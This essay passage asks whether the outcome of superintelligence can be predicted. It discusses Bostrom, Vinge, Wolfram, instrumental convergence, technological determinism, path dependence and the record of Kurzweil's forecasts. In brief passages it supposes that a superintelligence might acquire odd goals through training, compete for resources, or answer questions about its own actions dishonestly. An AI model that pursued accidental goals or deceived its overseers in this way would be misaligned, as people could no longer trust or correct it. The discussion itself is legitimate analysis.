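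Knowing a superintelligence's goal, and that it is better than us at reaching goals, still leaves most of the future unpredicted. The forecast "Kasparov wins" fits an immense number of final positions. A chess spectator seldom cares which one occurs, but people living with a superintelligence would care a great deal about which outcome it produced. They would also care how it got there, just as a cyclist can't ignore how a car is driven to the airport, even if the passenger only wants to catch a plane. Yampolskiy similarly says that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe.

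### Bostrom's reply and the track hypothesis

Bostrom told Vinge in 1998 that the claim of unpredictability is very strong. If it were true, he argued, nobody would have reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell what present actions would lead to.

This unwelcome consequence conflicts with Vinge's own advice, though it doesn't prove the claim false. In the 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and can make events less hostile to themselves. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where the right nudge may not be clear. That freedom is worth having only if people can predict that some nudges will work better than others.

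Nielsen suggested a more reasonable standard in the same debate. For something to be predictable in his sense, we only need grounds for thinking some futures more likely than others. For example, nobody was certain before the 1996 presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely.

Bostrom's track hypothesis is that the world will settle into an end state set by the first superintelligence's values. If so, someone might be able to make a detailed forecast. Because people will build or become the first superintelligence, they can influence its values. A forecaster would then need to list the values that influential people will probably hold at that time.

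Bostrom acknowledged that the list of goals is short only if the builders make no serious mistake. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose is turning the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one. Engineers who train a machine on examples might build something equally strange by accident. A complete list would then have to include every goal that training could accidentally produce, and nobody knows how many there are.

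The world might also not settle into any of the listed states. If one machine valued forests and an equally powerful one valued cities, they might divide the land between them, an outcome neither would have chosen alone. Bostrom suspected that there would not be several independent superintelligences, but thought that economics would predict some of their behaviour if there were.

### Why solving every problem leaves the outcome open

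As the track hypothesis implies, intelligence alone doesn't determine an end state. For example, if a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the score a chess program uses to evaluate positions, the program searches just as fast and as deeply as before, but for ways to lose instead of ways to win.

Suppose a machine can solve any engineering problem, and the owners of a river valley ask it for designs. It designs the dam that would produce the most electricity, a restored river that would support the most salmon, and canals that would irrigate the most farmland. All three problems are computable and now solved, but the valley still has three possible futures, because the dam would block the salmon and the canals would drain the river. The futures with a dam or canals were impossible before anyone knew how to build them. Solving problems can therefore make the future harder to predict, at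 least for someone who doesn't know what the owners want.

Someone has to say what counts as the right answer before the machine can solve the problem of what to do with the valley, which a defender of step 3 could reply is just one more problem for it. If the dam would yield 100 gigawatt-hours a year and the restored river 50,000 salmon, the choice depends on whether a thousand salmon are worth more than two gigawatt-hours. The machine can do the arithmetic for any exchange rate, but it needs a rate to start with.

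The reply would succeed if there were an objectively correct exchange rate that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on. Yudkowsky believed something like this in 1998, when he expected superintelligences to be better than people at working out the ultimate good and more likely to be influenced by it. He acknowledged that he was assuming moral questions are questions of truth. If he was right, all of Bostrom's tracks would lead to the same place.

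Bostrom rejected the idea. He thought a tendency to abandon one's old aims for worthier ones was at most a feature of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. Wolfram also denies that there is any ultimate, theoretically right set of principles for AI. This dispute is partly about metaethics and remains unsettled. But step 3 requires both that moral truths exist and that machines act on them. Intelligence may not be enough to make machines do so, just as a smoker can know that smoking is harmful and carry on.

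### Do most goals call for the same means?

A better argument is that part of the outcome is the same whatever the goal. In the valley, each of the three plans requires money, a survey and control of the land. Writers on AI use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as getting more energy and computing power. Yampolskiy thinks that final goals can be completely arbitrary, but that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate ones.

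A passage he quotes illustrates this with a giant alien machine. Someone who found metal pipes and superconducting cables inside it could infer that the pipes were made to keep their shape and the cables to carry power efficiently, without knowing what the machine was for. Similarly, Bostrom didn't need to know a superintelligence's values to predict that it would spread through space, presumably because more matter and energy would serve almost any values.

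"Almost any" is weaker than "universal", though. A machine whose only goal is to finish a calculation by noon and then switch itself off has no use for other stars. Yampolskiy also claims that all intermediate goals reduce to a single one, becoming the most intelligent agent possible. He gives no argument for this in his paper, and it seems doubtful. For example, a chess program with ten minutes left on its clock will lose if it spends all ten improving itself.

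Forecasters who know only the means common to many goals can also predict little of what people most want to know. If a superintelligence spread at half the speed of light, it would reach 500 light-years in a thousand years, whether it valued forests or park benches. A forecaster could calculate the size of the region from that speed, but not whether anyone lived there.

Agreement about means can even make the result less certain. All three groups in the valley want control of the same land, and they can't all have it. They will have to bargain or fight, and the outcome will depend on who is stronger. The convergence argument is a good reason to expect competition for resources, but we can't use it to predict who will win.

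### Where a machine's goals come from

Wolfram argues that no amount of computing power would make human choices unnecessary. Once a computational system is running, it follows its rules, so its direction has to come from "outside the system". Human goals, he says, come from biological evolution and culture. Machines might automate everything people care about at a given time, but computational irreducibility means that unexpected events will keep forcing people to make new choices. There will always be more paths than any machine can explore, and no theory determines which one to take. In Scientific American's *A World Run with Code*, he likewise excludes "the question of what we want to do" from what can be automated.

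This is too strong if it means that computation can never produce goals. Wolfram himself holds that brains are computationally equivalent to many other systems in nature, and people have goals. He also expects a "civilization of AIs" to develop its own history, though people may not recognise anything in it as a goal. His argument is more convincing as a claim about which goals a system has. Those depend on its rules and history, which we can't learn just from knowing that a machine can compute anything computable.

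In Wolfram's view, knowing a machine's principles would not be enough either. Even if people agreed on a constitution for AI, irreducibility would prevent them from foreseeing all its consequences. This counts against a detailed forecast based on Bostrom's tracks, but not against every forecast. Wolfram thinks any irreducible process has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that someone can predict without running the whole process. He concedes that these may not be the features people find interesting.

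Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) considers minds with far more neurons than ours. Such minds could not overcome irreducibility, but they might recognise more of the predictable features. Human languages each have about 30,000 common words, and a larger mind might use millions. Wolfram thinks people may be able to discuss these minds meaningfully because the concepts of computation are general enough to cover them, whereas a cat could not be asked to understand algebra. This is a fair answer to Vinge's example of the dog, but describing a mind in general terms is much easier than forecasting its decisions. The publisher's description of the 2026 book edition of Wolfram's earlier essay still describes the human contribution as defining goals.

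If he is right about larger minds, a superintelligence could foresee more of the future than people can, while its own decisions could remain hard for people to predict. People could ask it for forecasts, including forecasts of its own actions, but whether it answered honestly would depend on its goals.

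## Whether technology leads to one outcome

Intelligence alone doesn't determine what machines will do with the world, but the history of technology might. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a fixed path and shapes society regardless of what people want. If it is true, step 3 of the argument from computability, that the solutions lead to one outcome, might hold.

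Determinists often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence: that someone will invent a thing, that people will adopt it, and that it will change society in a particular way. Several people were close to inventing the telephone in the 1870s, but its uses differed from place to place. From 1893, subscribers in Budapest used it to listen to news and concerts, much as people later used radio, while American telephone companies spent decades selling it mainly as a tool for business. The historical evidence is fairly good for the claim about invention, weaker for the one about adoption, and weakest for the one about social change.

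### Did the telephone need Alexander Graham Bell?

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office. Such coincidences are common. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor turns out to be. They also thought that nobody could know of an invention in advance, so their view partly supports step 3 but doesn't support step 4, the claim that someone can know the outcome now.

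In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2009) thinks that once the supporting technology exists, the next step appears "as if on cue". Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, so Kelly considers the electric bulb inevitable, though not Edison's version with its filament of carbonised bamboo. The inventor Danny Hillis described the process to him as a funnel. Of 10,000 people who think of an invention, perhaps 1,000 imagine how it might work, 100 think through the details, ten get it to work, and one gets it widely adopted.

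To measure how common simultaneous invention is, someone has to count the inventions that only one person made as well as the coincidences. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, did this for about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found that 105 had attracted more than one apparently independent effort, including descriptions of a workable idea, and that in 72 cases more than one effort succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries, unknown to one another, discovered stainless steel. The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time, but Potter's count suggests that this claim is too strong.

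Kelly also relies on the psychologist Dean Simonton, who combined several lists into 1,546 cases. The number of discoverers per discovery followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare and independent events produce. To Kelly, this means that luck largely decides who finds what. But the same pattern implies that luck also leaves some things unfound. In Potter's sample, 38 percent of the inventions had a second success or near success. If the number of inventors follows a Poisson distribution, that figure implies an average of 0.9 inventors per possible invention, with about 41 percent of possible inventions having none. This rough calculation treats all inventions as equally likely and ignores people who gave up when they heard that a rival had succeeded. Still, many inventions can be made more than once while many others are missed, at least for a time.

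Everyday research has fewer duplicates than famous inventions. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, estimates from several studies that about 2 or 3 percent of scientific papers report a discovery that another team made independently. Some of the best data come from biologists who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a shared database before publication. More than one team had worked independently on 2.9 percent of the proteins. If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody else makes it within twenty years is 54 percent (0.97²⁰). Clancy supposes that the yearly chance might be 10 percent for an important discovery, which lowers the twenty-year figure to 12 percent. He concludes that someone else would be fairly certain to make the major discoveries eventually, but that the minor ones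 might not be made.

He worries most about ideas that nobody recognises as important beforehand, since few people look for them. Potter is less worried, because his list of historic inventions includes some of this kind, such as electrical induction, and still shows many duplicates. But his list can't include ideas that everyone missed.

Separated communities of researchers offer a better test. During the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, the topics of the two sides' scientific papers grew less similar each year. Soviet and American mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had asked everyone in America who might solve a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on similar problems.

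Another difficulty is that an invention looks more inevitable the more vaguely Kelly describes it. "A bulb with a bamboo filament" wasn't bound to happen, "an incandescent bulb" probably was, and "some kind of electric light" was even more likely. Unlike a historian, a forecaster has to choose the level of detail before the event. Kelly admits that the details sometimes matter most. During or shortly before the race for the atomic bomb, six separate teams worked out the formula for whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb.

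### One avenue of advance

Bell and Gray had read many of the same books and worked in the same industry. Their inventing the telephone at about the same time suggests that it was a likely next step for people with their shared background, but not that everyone had to end up with that background.

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) defended this larger claim in *Do Machines Make History?*. He believed that the steam mill had to follow the hand mill, and nuclear power had to follow electricity, because technology has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". His evidence, which he didn't consider proof, included simultaneous inventions and the absence of technological leaps. For example, nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. He also thought that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25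 or even 50 years ahead, though their willingness is weak evidence that they would be right.

His explanation is more persuasive than his evidence. Engineers can't use knowledge that nobody has, and they need the skill to build what they understand. James Watt and Matthew Boulton knew how a steam engine should work but still struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder. Many industries have to change together before a new machine becomes a working technology, and this requires a division of labour and a stock of capital that societies build up slowly.

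These constraints determine which inventions must come before others, but they don't fix a single path. Suppose invention B requires A, and D requires C. Six of the 24 possible orders of the four inventions satisfy both requirements. The requirements also don't guarantee that anyone will invent D. Heilbroner quotes a count of 21 basically different ways of flying and 20 or 30 ways of controlling births. He took such clusters as a sign that invention follows an orderly course, but they also show that many different routes can lead to the same end.

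Kelly tests the idea on continents that had little contact in prehistory. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 early innovations that arose separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and the region of East Asia and Australia. Twenty-two of them also arose in the Americas. Kelly compared the order in which they appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 for three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would mean identical sequences.

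Kelly's correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because a rough progression from stone tools to farming and metal could produce it without any finer regularity. Suppose the inventions fall into four eras of equal size, the eras always come in the same order, and the order within each era is random. If his figure is an ordinary rank correlation, two regions would then have an expected correlation of 1 − 1/4², or about 0.94. The catalogue also includes only inventions that several regions made, so an invention unique to one region would not lower the correlation. The wheel is at least close to such a case, because people in the ancient Americas put wheels on toys but, as far as archaeologists can tell, not on carts.

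Inventions also don't reliably appear as soon as they become possible. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes, Potter reports that the science and technology behind the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom avoids these problems by claiming nothing about order or dates. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states his idea as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that physics allows, if scientific and technological development does not stop. Bostrom's own wording is narrower and covers only "important basic capabilities".

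This argument is attractive because small yearly chances add up, but it depends heavily on development continuing. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone achieves a certain capability, the chance that somebody has done so is 63 percent after a century and more than 99.99 percent after a thousand years. If there is also a 1 percent chance each year that development stops for good, the chance that anyone ever achieves the capability falls to about 50 percent. The chance of success can also stay low even if development never stops. If the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years as the promising approaches run out, the total chance is only about 14 percent, however long people keep trying.

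Bostrom doesn't assume that technological development will continue without a break. *The Future of Humanity* discusses four families of scenarios: extinction, the recurrent collapse of civilisation, a plateau, and a posthuman condition. Only some of these allow uninterrupted development.

The word "eventually" also makes the conjecture less useful for predicting what will happen in any particular century. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers at MIT predicted in the 1960s that people would commonly buy computing from a central utility by the 1980s. They were right about what is now called the cloud, but about thirty years too early, and the conjecture would have been equally consistent with an error of three hundred years.

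Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns only what people could do. A civilisation with every basic capability could build many dangerous machines, and it could also detect and stop anyone who tried to build them. We can't predict from the capabilities alone which ones people will use, and some uses exclude others.

### Inventions that waited, and old ones that stayed

In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a device that turned by steam, but nobody used it to drive a mill. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* notes that gunsmiths made revolvers in the 1500s, about three centuries before the weapon became common. Heilbroner gives the example of manufacturing with interchangeable parts, which appeared in France and then independently in England but took hold in neither country for lack of government interest or demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported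 it, labour was expensive and there were no guilds.

The transistor had a similar history. Two German physicists working for Westinghouse in Paris invented one shortly after Bell Labs did. France put its money into nuclear power instead of modernising its telephones, so Westinghouse saw no market there and closed the laboratory. By Kelly's standard, the second invention supports inevitability, but the closure mattered more for predicting where the electronics industry would grow.

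The historian David Edgerton thinks accounts of technology go wrong by concentrating on inventions. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he looks at what people used. The German army, famous for its tanks, invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses. Around 2000, factories made roughly twice as many bicycles as cars each year. Someone who looked only at the newest inventions would have concluded much too early that the age of the horse and the bicycle was over.

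Edgerton also argues that the importance of a technology depends on the alternatives. If a country without railways would have dug more canals, the effect of the railway is only the difference between the two. This argument partly supports step 3 and partly weakens it. If several technologies do much the same job, history could converge on similar results whichever one people choose. But a society can also often decline a particular technology without unacceptable losses.

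### An urn with a different result every time

Adoption can take different courses even if everyone has the same tastes and the same technologies to choose from. In a simple analogy, someone draws a ball at random from an urn that contains one red ball and one blue ball, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats.

The proportion of red balls settles down in every run. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more can't change the proportion by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But one run may settle at 20 percent red and another at 90 percent. Before the first draw, every final proportion from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

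The reason is easy to see after two draws. The chance that both are red is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, because the urn holds two red balls and one blue at the second draw. The chance that both are blue is also ⅓, which leaves ⅓ for one of each. In general, any particular order of r red and b blue draws has the probability

r! × b! ÷ (n + 1)!

where n = r + b and r! means r × (r − 1) × … × 1. There are n! ÷ (r! × b!) such orders, so the probability of getting r red draws in any order is 1/(n + 1), the same for every r.

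This is path dependence, meaning that the final outcome depends on early and often accidental events. It differs from ordinary chance, where early draws stop mattering. If each ball went back without a companion, the share of red draws would approach one half in every run. Path dependence also differs from chaos, because forecasting gets easier as time passes. At the start, nobody can usefully predict the final share. But once the urn holds 100 balls, 80 of them red, the final share will be within about eight points of 80 percent in 95 percent of runs.

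Someone who saw only the last part of one run would see a steady proportion and might take it for a law. We could make the same mistake when we infer from history that an outcome was inevitable, because history has run only once.

The economist Brian Arthur used the same idea to explain how technologies compete. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) describes customers who arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, perhaps because makers improve it or more mechanics learn to repair it.

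Suppose that people choosing between technologies A and B value their favourite 10 points more than its rival, and that each earlier user of a technology adds one point to its value. Once A is more than 10 users ahead, even people who prefer B will choose A, so B never recovers. Before that, each customer moves the lead up or down by one at random, and one technology gets 11 users ahead after 121 customers (11²) on average. Each is equally likely to win. If earlier users added nothing, the two would share the market about equally every time.

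The urn can end up with any mixture, but in this version of Arthur's model one technology takes the whole market. That result also depends on his assumptions. If the benefit of having more users levels off at eight points, nobody abandons their favourite and both technologies survive. Arthur assumes that customers don't look ahead, but a company that owned a much better technology could give it away to the first few customers, knowing that it would profit once the rest followed.

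### The keyboard and the bicycle

The economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of path dependence. According to his *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the inventor Christopher Latham Sholes arranged the letters partly to stop the type bars of early machines from jamming. Typists learned the arrangement, offices bought machines that typists could use, and schools taught the layout that offices used. By the time better machines had removed the need for this arrangement, switching was too expensive for any one person. August Dvorak patented a different layout in the 1930s, and David cites US Navy experiments in which the faster typing it allowed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

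Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's report badly documented and its comparisons unfair, and noted that Dvorak had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies. In a 1956 government test, retraining on Dvorak's layout brought no advantage over further practice on QWERTY. Research on finger movements suggested that Dvorak's layout was only a few percent faster. Before QWERTY won, early manufacturers had also competed fiercely, with several layouts and public typing contests.

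Liebowitz and Margolis have the better evidence on waste, and David's example doesn't show that markets get stuck with much worse technology. But step 3 requires a single possible outcome, so if Dvorak could have become the standard, that would count against it even if people typed no faster. France still uses AZERTY and Germany QWERTZ, which makes it hard to believe that typing had only one possible result. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish harmless path dependence from the kind that leaves people with an avoidable loss, and they object mainly to claims about the second kind. However, the case is poor evidence that possible futures differ greatly, because few people's lives would have gone differently with another keyboard layout.

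In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s was effectively two machines, because athletic young men saw it as fast and daring while many women and older men saw it as dangerous. Designers tried various solutions for different riders, and the low "safety" bicycle with a chain to the rear wheel prevailed only after about two decades. Air-filled tyres first appeared as a way to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them began to win.

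Engineering explains more of the bicycle's development than Pinch and Bijker allowed. Early bicycles had high front wheels because the pedals turned the wheel directly, so a larger wheel took the rider farther with each turn. A wheel 1.5 metres across moves the rider 4.7 metres per turn of the pedals, while one of 0.7 metres moves the rider only 2.2. A chain that turns a 0.7-metre rear wheel twice per turn of the pedals gives 4.4 metres without the risk of a long fall, so reliable chains removed most of the high wheel's advantage. The cycling historian Nick Clayton criticised Pinch and Bijker in 2002 for relying on poor secondary histories and neglecting such technical matters.

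Social groups clearly affected which problems bicycle designers worked on and when. But makers all over the world ended up building much the same safety bicycle, and the high-wheeler seems unlikely to have survived beside it for ordinary use. The bicycle looks more like a case of convergence than the keyboard does, probably because the safety bicycle was much better for most riders.

### Two technologies that worked

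People may also fail to converge on the better machine because they disagree about what "better" includes. The Anglo-French airliner Concorde carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound and flew from London to New York in around three and a half hours, less than half the usual time. Airlines took options on more than 70, but only 14 entered service, with British Airways and Air France, because the aircraft was noisy, burned a lot of fuel and cost too much to run. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms. The Soviet rival, the Tu-144, made only 55 passenger flights.

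Concorde flew its last passengers in 2003. Airliners today cruise at around 900 kilometres an hour, about as fast as the Boeing 707 did when it entered service in 1958. Extending the trend in passenger speeds from the biplane to Concorde would have given a badly wrong forecast for the next half-century, even though engineers knew how to build faster airliners.

Nuclear power had a more varied fate, because governments and voters in similar countries made opposite decisions:

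| Country | Decision | Nuclear share of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| France | Launched a large building programme in 1974 | About two-thirds in 2024 |
| Germany | Closed its last three reactors in April 2023 | About 30 percent in 2000, none since the closure |
| Italy | Gave up nuclear power after a referendum in 1987 and closed its last reactors in 1990 | A few percent in the mid-1980s, none since 1990 |
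| Austria | Built a reactor, then rejected it in a referendum in 1978 by 50.5 to 49.5 percent | None |
| Japan | Shut down its reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, then restarted some | Over a quarter in 2010, none in 2014, less than a tenth in 2023 |

Austria had already completed a nuclear reactor when its voters rejected nuclear power by a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. France and Germany also made different choices about nuclear power, although the physics is the same in both and both are rich industrial countries that trade electricity with each other.

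A determinist could answer that these are delays, since Japan has gone back to nuclear power and in 2025 President Trump ordered American regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. This may be right, but if a fifty-year ban counts as a delay, it is hard to say what evidence would count against inevitability. Even if these were delays, someone who wanted to fly to New York in 1990 or build a power station in 1980 had to work within the limits of the time.

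Neither case is a fair test of technologies that give their owners a decisive advantage. Austria could buy electricity from its neighbours, so it lost little by never opening its reactor. A country deciding whether to give up a weapon its enemies would keep faces a much harder choice, and determinists who stress competition have a stronger argument in such cases.

### Whether the same machine makes the same society

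Karl Marx wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits this remark with launching the modern debate about determinism, and Heilbroner's article with renewing it. But the sociologist Donald MacKenzie notes evidence from the historian Marc Bloch that feudal lords tried to suppress hand mills. They preferred large water mills, where they could more easily collect dues from everyone who came to grind grain. So the lords' power helped to determine which mill people used.

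Heilbroner kept a weaker version of Marx's idea, in which a technology requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision. Craftsmen with hand tools could work at home and choose their hours, while a steam-driven factory needed people in one place when the machinery was running. He called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James. He thought technology strongly influences how work is organised, but that other causes matter too, and that technology influences politics less than it influences work. The Soviet Union and the United States, for example, ran similar factories under very different governments.

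Even at work, technology's influence is easy to exaggerate. Heilbroner quotes a warning against the claim that typewriters brought women into offices, since Japan had women office workers but hardly any typewriters. Engineers also design machines to suit the education and cost of the available workers, so the workforce influences technology too.

He also limited his theory to a period in which societies pursue production through markets or central plans but have few means of controlling technical change. He thought technology seems to move by itself in such societies, and that determinism would become less true if people developed better means of control. He expected the computer to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but could not say whether it would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar".

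### Is the disagreement about AI philosophical?

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about history and philosophy, not the technology. They call people who believe it will "transformationalists", whether their belief is strong or weak. Besides Kurzweil, they count Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, among the strong ones, who think the transformation is inevitable. Suleyman sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself, and sometimes explains it by demand, falling costs and companies' incentives. Those explanations are more sensible, but they don't show that the transformation is inevitable, because demand and costs also kept most airlines from buying Concorde.

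The "skeptics" also come in two kinds. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, make long-range forecasts themselves and dispute only the shape of the curve. Strong skeptics think such forecasts can't be meaningful or aren't worth making. Fisher and Severini's examples are the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who refused to estimate the effects of AI more than ten years ahead.

They trace the disagreement to three questions. Can there be intelligence without biology, and could we recognise it? How far ahead should anyone try to predict technology? And will progress speed up, hold steady or slow down? For the last question, they describe three possible worlds: stagnation if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, a steady state if they grow at the same rate, and the singularity if bottlenecks grow more slowly. They think none of the answers can be scientifically proven.

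That is true, but nobody can prove a weather forecast either, and meteorology isn't philosophy. Evidence can make one answer much more likely than another. Fisher and Severini themselves cite the estimate by Bloom and his colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If that continues, the growth rate depends on how fast research effort increases, which economists can at least roughly measure:

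| World | Research effort | Growth after 26 years, starting at 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | Stays the same | 0.5 percent |
| Steady state | Doubles every 13 years | 2 percent |
| Singularity | Doubles every 6.5 years | 8 percent |

Part of the dispute is therefore whether machines that do research can double the total effort more often than every 13 years, and whether they would change how fast productivity falls. The table also shows that "exponential" is a poor name for what divides the camps, because growth of 2 percent a year is exponential, with a doubling time of 35 years. The singularity world requires the growth rate itself to keep rising.

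The question about non-biological intelligence is philosophical if it concerns consciousness or real understanding, as it did for the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, whom Fisher and Severini cite. But whether AI transforms society depends mainly on what it can do. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 would count as solutions even if the machines understood nothing. The proofs also bear on Acemoglu's argument that systems trained on human behaviour won't do better than humans. He was writing about tasks that lack good information on the desired outcome, whereas software can check a mathematical proof. His doubts may still prove justified for management or design.

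How far ahead to predict is also partly a practical question. Farmer and Lafond's measurements of forecasting errors help answer it, but they can't show whether the same pattern would hold through a change as great as the arrival of superhuman machines. On that point, Fisher and Severini have a stronger case. People who agree on all the data may still disagree about whether a trend since the Big Bang is evidence about the next decade. Measurement also can't settle how much life would have to change before we called it transformed.

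Fisher and Severini also ask too much of transformationalists when they say that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must argue that technology will keep growing exponentially. An engineer might think that present systems need only a few more improvements, which researchers will make at an ordinary pace. This would be a judgment about particular machines, and it could be wrong for technical reasons.

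Their typology leaves out a disagreement that step 3 has to address. Two strong transformationalists can be equally certain that AI will change everything but expect different societies, one run by capitalists and the other by commissars, to use Heilbroner's examples.

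## How singularity and AI forecasts have fared

Step 4 of the argument from computability is that someone can know the outcome now. Forecasters have published dates for human-level AI since the middle of the twentieth century, so we can compare their forecasts with what happened. They have predicted how fast computers and AI systems would improve better than they have predicted how people would live. For example, Kurzweil's predictions about daily life in 2019 were mostly wrong, but his 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029 looks more reasonable now than it did then. At the end of 2026, forecasts for machines that could replace human experts still range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

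### How well did Kurzweil predict 2009 and 2019?

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019 and later years up to 2099. He has graded his predictions for 2009 twice. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that in January 2010, after a blogger listed seven that seemed to have failed, Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 and that only one was simply wrong. Later that year he published a longer review, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, which covers 147 predictions from the same book. According to *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a blog post by another futurist, he rated 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent, a figure Kurzweil still quoted in an interview with Fortune (2017).

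Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to rate Kurzweil's predictions. In his first study, in 2013, they rated a little under half of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true. In his second, in 2020, 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgments of 105 predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the second study's results, which the table compares with Kurzweil's two counts.

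| Who marked the predictions | Year predicted | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, later in 2010 | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers' figures include predictions they called weakly true or weakly false, and add up to 101 because of rounding. Armstrong's first study is the fairer comparison with Kurzweil's marks, since both concern 2009. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of Forbes also reviewed the 2009 predictions and found most of them wrong. One was that cheaper computing would have brought continued economic expansion, but in early 2009 the United States was in its worst recession since the 1930s.

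### Why the marks differ

How well a forecast scores depends largely on how the marker reads ordinary sentences. "People wear computer displays in their glasses" could mean that most people do, that many do or that somebody somewhere does. Kurzweil defended his prediction about such displays by saying that he had never claimed they would be common. He had written that translation software for phone calls would be "commonly used", and defended this by pointing to apps that appeared at the end of 2009. John Rennie, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, complains that Kurzweil rejects literal readings as short-sighted but relies on exact wording when it helps him.

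Kurzweil also counted some predictions as correct before they had come true. In his January 2010 tally, "essentially correct" meant that a prediction would come true within a few years. That rule is generous, given that he told Fortune he studies technology trends because "timing is important to everything". The miss he named in that interview was his prediction of self-driving cars by 2009. The first driverless car service open to the public began in Phoenix in 2020.

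Other predictions were easy to make. Admirers credit Kurzweil with foreseeing in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach libraries and databases around the world. But by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals on Minitel, a national network, to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" into clothing and the environment by 2010. Rennie replies that if smartphones count, this had already happened, because BlackBerry and Treo phones had been on sale since 2002.

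An overall score is hard to interpret when it combines easy and bold predictions. Suppose 60 of a forecaster's 100 predictions describe things already on the market and the other 40 are bold. If 95 percent of the easy predictions and 25 percent of the bold ones come true, the forecaster scores 67 percent, but the next bold prediction has only a 25 percent chance of coming true.

The score also depends on how the marker divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would mainly use portable computers, that these would come in many shapes and sizes, and that people would commonly wear them in rings, earrings and clothing. A marker who counts this as one prediction may call it wrong, while one who splits it into three can mark two of them right.

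Some of these problems bias the assessments against Kurzweil. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's report on the 2009 predictions, points out that a marker who misunderstands a prediction is in effect marking a random one, and most random predictions are false. Kurzweil's complaint about the blogger's seven examples was also fair, because anyone can find seven failures among a hundred predictions. Armstrong's second study avoided this problem by using a long list of predictions and many markers.

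Like Kurzweil, other forecasters often mark themselves generously. The futurist who reported the breakdown of Kurzweil's results had reviewed his own group's forecasts from the 1990s and found 66 percent correct and another 22 percent essentially correct. The total of 88 percent is close to Kurzweil's 86 percent.

### What Kurzweil got right

Getting nearly half of so many specific predictions right ten years ahead is respectable. Rennie calls Kurzweil "very good on trends" and says he understands well how technologies feed into one another over the near term. Kurzweil's worst failures for 2019 were about virtual reality. He expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether someone was in the room, and equally convincing simulated touch to be widely available. One person who had graded his earlier predictions thought he overestimated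 changes in hardware and biology but predicted software much better.

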